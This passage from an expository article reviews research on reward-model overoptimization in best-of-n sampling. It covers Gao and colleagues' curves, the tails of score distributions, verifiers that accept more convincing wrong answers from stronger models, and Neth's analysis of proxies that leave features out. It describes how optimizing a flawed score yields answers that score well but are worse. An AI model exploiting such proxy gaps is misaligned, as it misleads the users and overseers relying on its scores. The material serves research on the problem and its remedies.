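In their other example, quality is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail because poor answers tend to have large errors. Expected quality now falls towards 0, the worst possible value, as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that it falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. This is because fewer answers then pass a given threshold. Far out in the tail, expected quality is about equal to the share of answers that pass, however heavy the tail is, so keeping one answer in 1,000 leaves an average quality of about 0.001.

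### What real reward models do

In an early and influential study, Gao and colleagues measured how selection affects quality. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used this model to label which answer in each pair was better, trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

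As n increased, true quality rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

d (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, selected answers of higher true quality.

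Regressional Goodhart alone cannot produce this curve, because in that model quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the selected answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

Independent errors with heavy tails could also make quality rise and then fall, but not below its starting level. The fitted curve does fall below that level, once d is more than twice its value at the peak. But if the peak were at n = 1,000 answers, the curve would cross the starting level at about 50 billion, so best-of-n experiments are unlikely to reach that point.

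Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random strings and the larger model's scores on the chatbot's texts were approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found none with scores high enough to suggest a heavy tail.

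These are measurements of scores, not errors, since nobody knew the texts' true quality. But a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, because quality would have to cancel the extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from errors that depend on quality. They also mention that the reward models in the two studies may have had different tails.

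A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so quality can be separated from error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the errors depended on quality.

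With normal scores, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall. At small n, the correct answers win because of their higher average. At large n, the incorrect ones win because their scores reach further into the tail, and accuracy eventually approaches zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the turn comes at about

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

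If correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 2, n* is only about 7. At n*, the typical best scores of the two groups are equal, but accuracy may peak at a slightly different n.

In their experiments, accuracy often improved more slowly than it would with a perfect checker, and in some cases it declined. They also tested a rule for stopping early, which fits two normal curves to the scores without knowing which answers are correct. With the reward model most prone to this decline, the rule raised accuracy on the data sets where large n had lowered it, and it required fewer answers.

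Selection can also be worse than chance. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which reward models chose the best of 12 generated images for each of 160 difficult prompts. One model, trained on image captions that the researchers had deliberately altered, picked images that passed an automatic check 6.5 percentage points less often than random picks did. Another, trained on the image generator's own successes and failures, did 5.4 points better than random. It was also a larger model, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. If the first model's shortfall is real, independent errors could not have caused it, but with 160 prompts it could be due to chance.

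### Better answers with more convincing mistakes

If each answer is either right or wrong, turning some wrong answers into right ones cannot lower the accuracy of the selection, as long as the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. If a corrected answer is chosen, the selection is right, and if it isn't, one fewer wrong answer is competing. Accuracy can fall only if the remaining wrong answers score higher or the right ones score lower.

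There is evidence that stronger models write more convincing wrong answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and used the same models as verifiers to judge whether answers were correct. When stronger models wrote the answers, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a case in which a verifier's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 percent as the answering model got stronger.

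Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that the verifier accepts right answers at rate A and wrong ones at rate B. If the user receives a random accepted answer, it is right with probability

pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and the user gets only answers it accepts. If a weak model is right 40 percent of the time and the verifier rejects 68 percent of its wrong answers, 65 percent of the answers the user gets are right. If a stronger model is right 50 percent of the time but the verifier rejects only 17 percent of its wrong answers, that share falls to 52 percent. The stronger model would have to be right about 63 percent of the time to match the weaker model's 65 percent. The two rejection rates are real, but the other numbers are invented, and a model whose mistakes are this much harder to detect may well be right much more often.

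Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy among the answers that a verifier accepted. Using GPT-4o as the verifier shrank the lead of a 27-billion-parameter model over a related 9-billion-parameter model by 75.7 percent but did not reverse it.

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison with best-of-n. They selected answers from language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using reward models of the same size for both. The larger language model did better overall but gained less from selection. True quality peaked at almost the same n for both, and the gap between score and true quality was about the same. The better source of answers therefore did not lower the achieved value, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

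Neither experiment directly tests whether improving every answer can lower V. A stronger model writes different answers, and some of them may be worse than the weaker model's. A direct test would be to revise each answer in a fixed set, check that none had become worse, and compare the answers the same reward model picks before and after. The calculations above suggest trying this with a moderate number of answers and improving the weak ones most, but not so much that picking a weak answer over a strong one becomes harmless.

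### Scores that leave something out

A score can also be wrong without any noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses proxies that respond to only some of what matters. For example, a reward model might register an answer's clarity and politeness but not its accuracy. Averaging over more raters or repeated measurements would not help, because every measurement would leave out accuracy.

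Neth builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, the state of the world has several features. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. If optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise taking resources from it could still raise the proxy.

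Neth illustrates this with happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total utility of 6.64. Someone who measures only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If they start with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if they start with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

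Maximizing the proxy is therefore not always harmful. Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which it eventually is. Some feature the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. This holds if one starts with 3 of each, but not with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a different condition. Neth criticizes it partly because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

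Best-of-n selection is less extreme than full optimization because it can only choose among answers that the language model has written. When n is small, the winner may be close to average on the features that the reward model omits. As n grows, the winner gets worse on those features if answers that do very well on the measured features tend to do badly on the omitted ones.

Omitted features can still make improvement harmful, even with two candidates and no noise. Suppose that candidate A has 3 points of happiness and 3 of beauty, and candidate B has 2.9 of happiness and none of beauty. A selector who sees only happiness picks A, whose total value is 6. Both candidates then improve by 0.3 points, A in beauty and B in happiness. The selector now picks B, and V falls from 6 to 3.2.

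Equal gains in true quality do harm here because they change the candidates' scores by different amounts. There is no noise, so the noise scale does not limit the loss, which can be as large as the difference between candidates in what the score leaves out.

Neth considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. One is to change the proxy as circumstances change, but this requires measuring features that people left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest strategy is to stop when things start to get worse, which requires only an overall sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. For best-of-n, that would mean having people check a sample of the selected answers whenever the language model improves, instead of relying on the reward model's scores, which can rise while the answers get worse.
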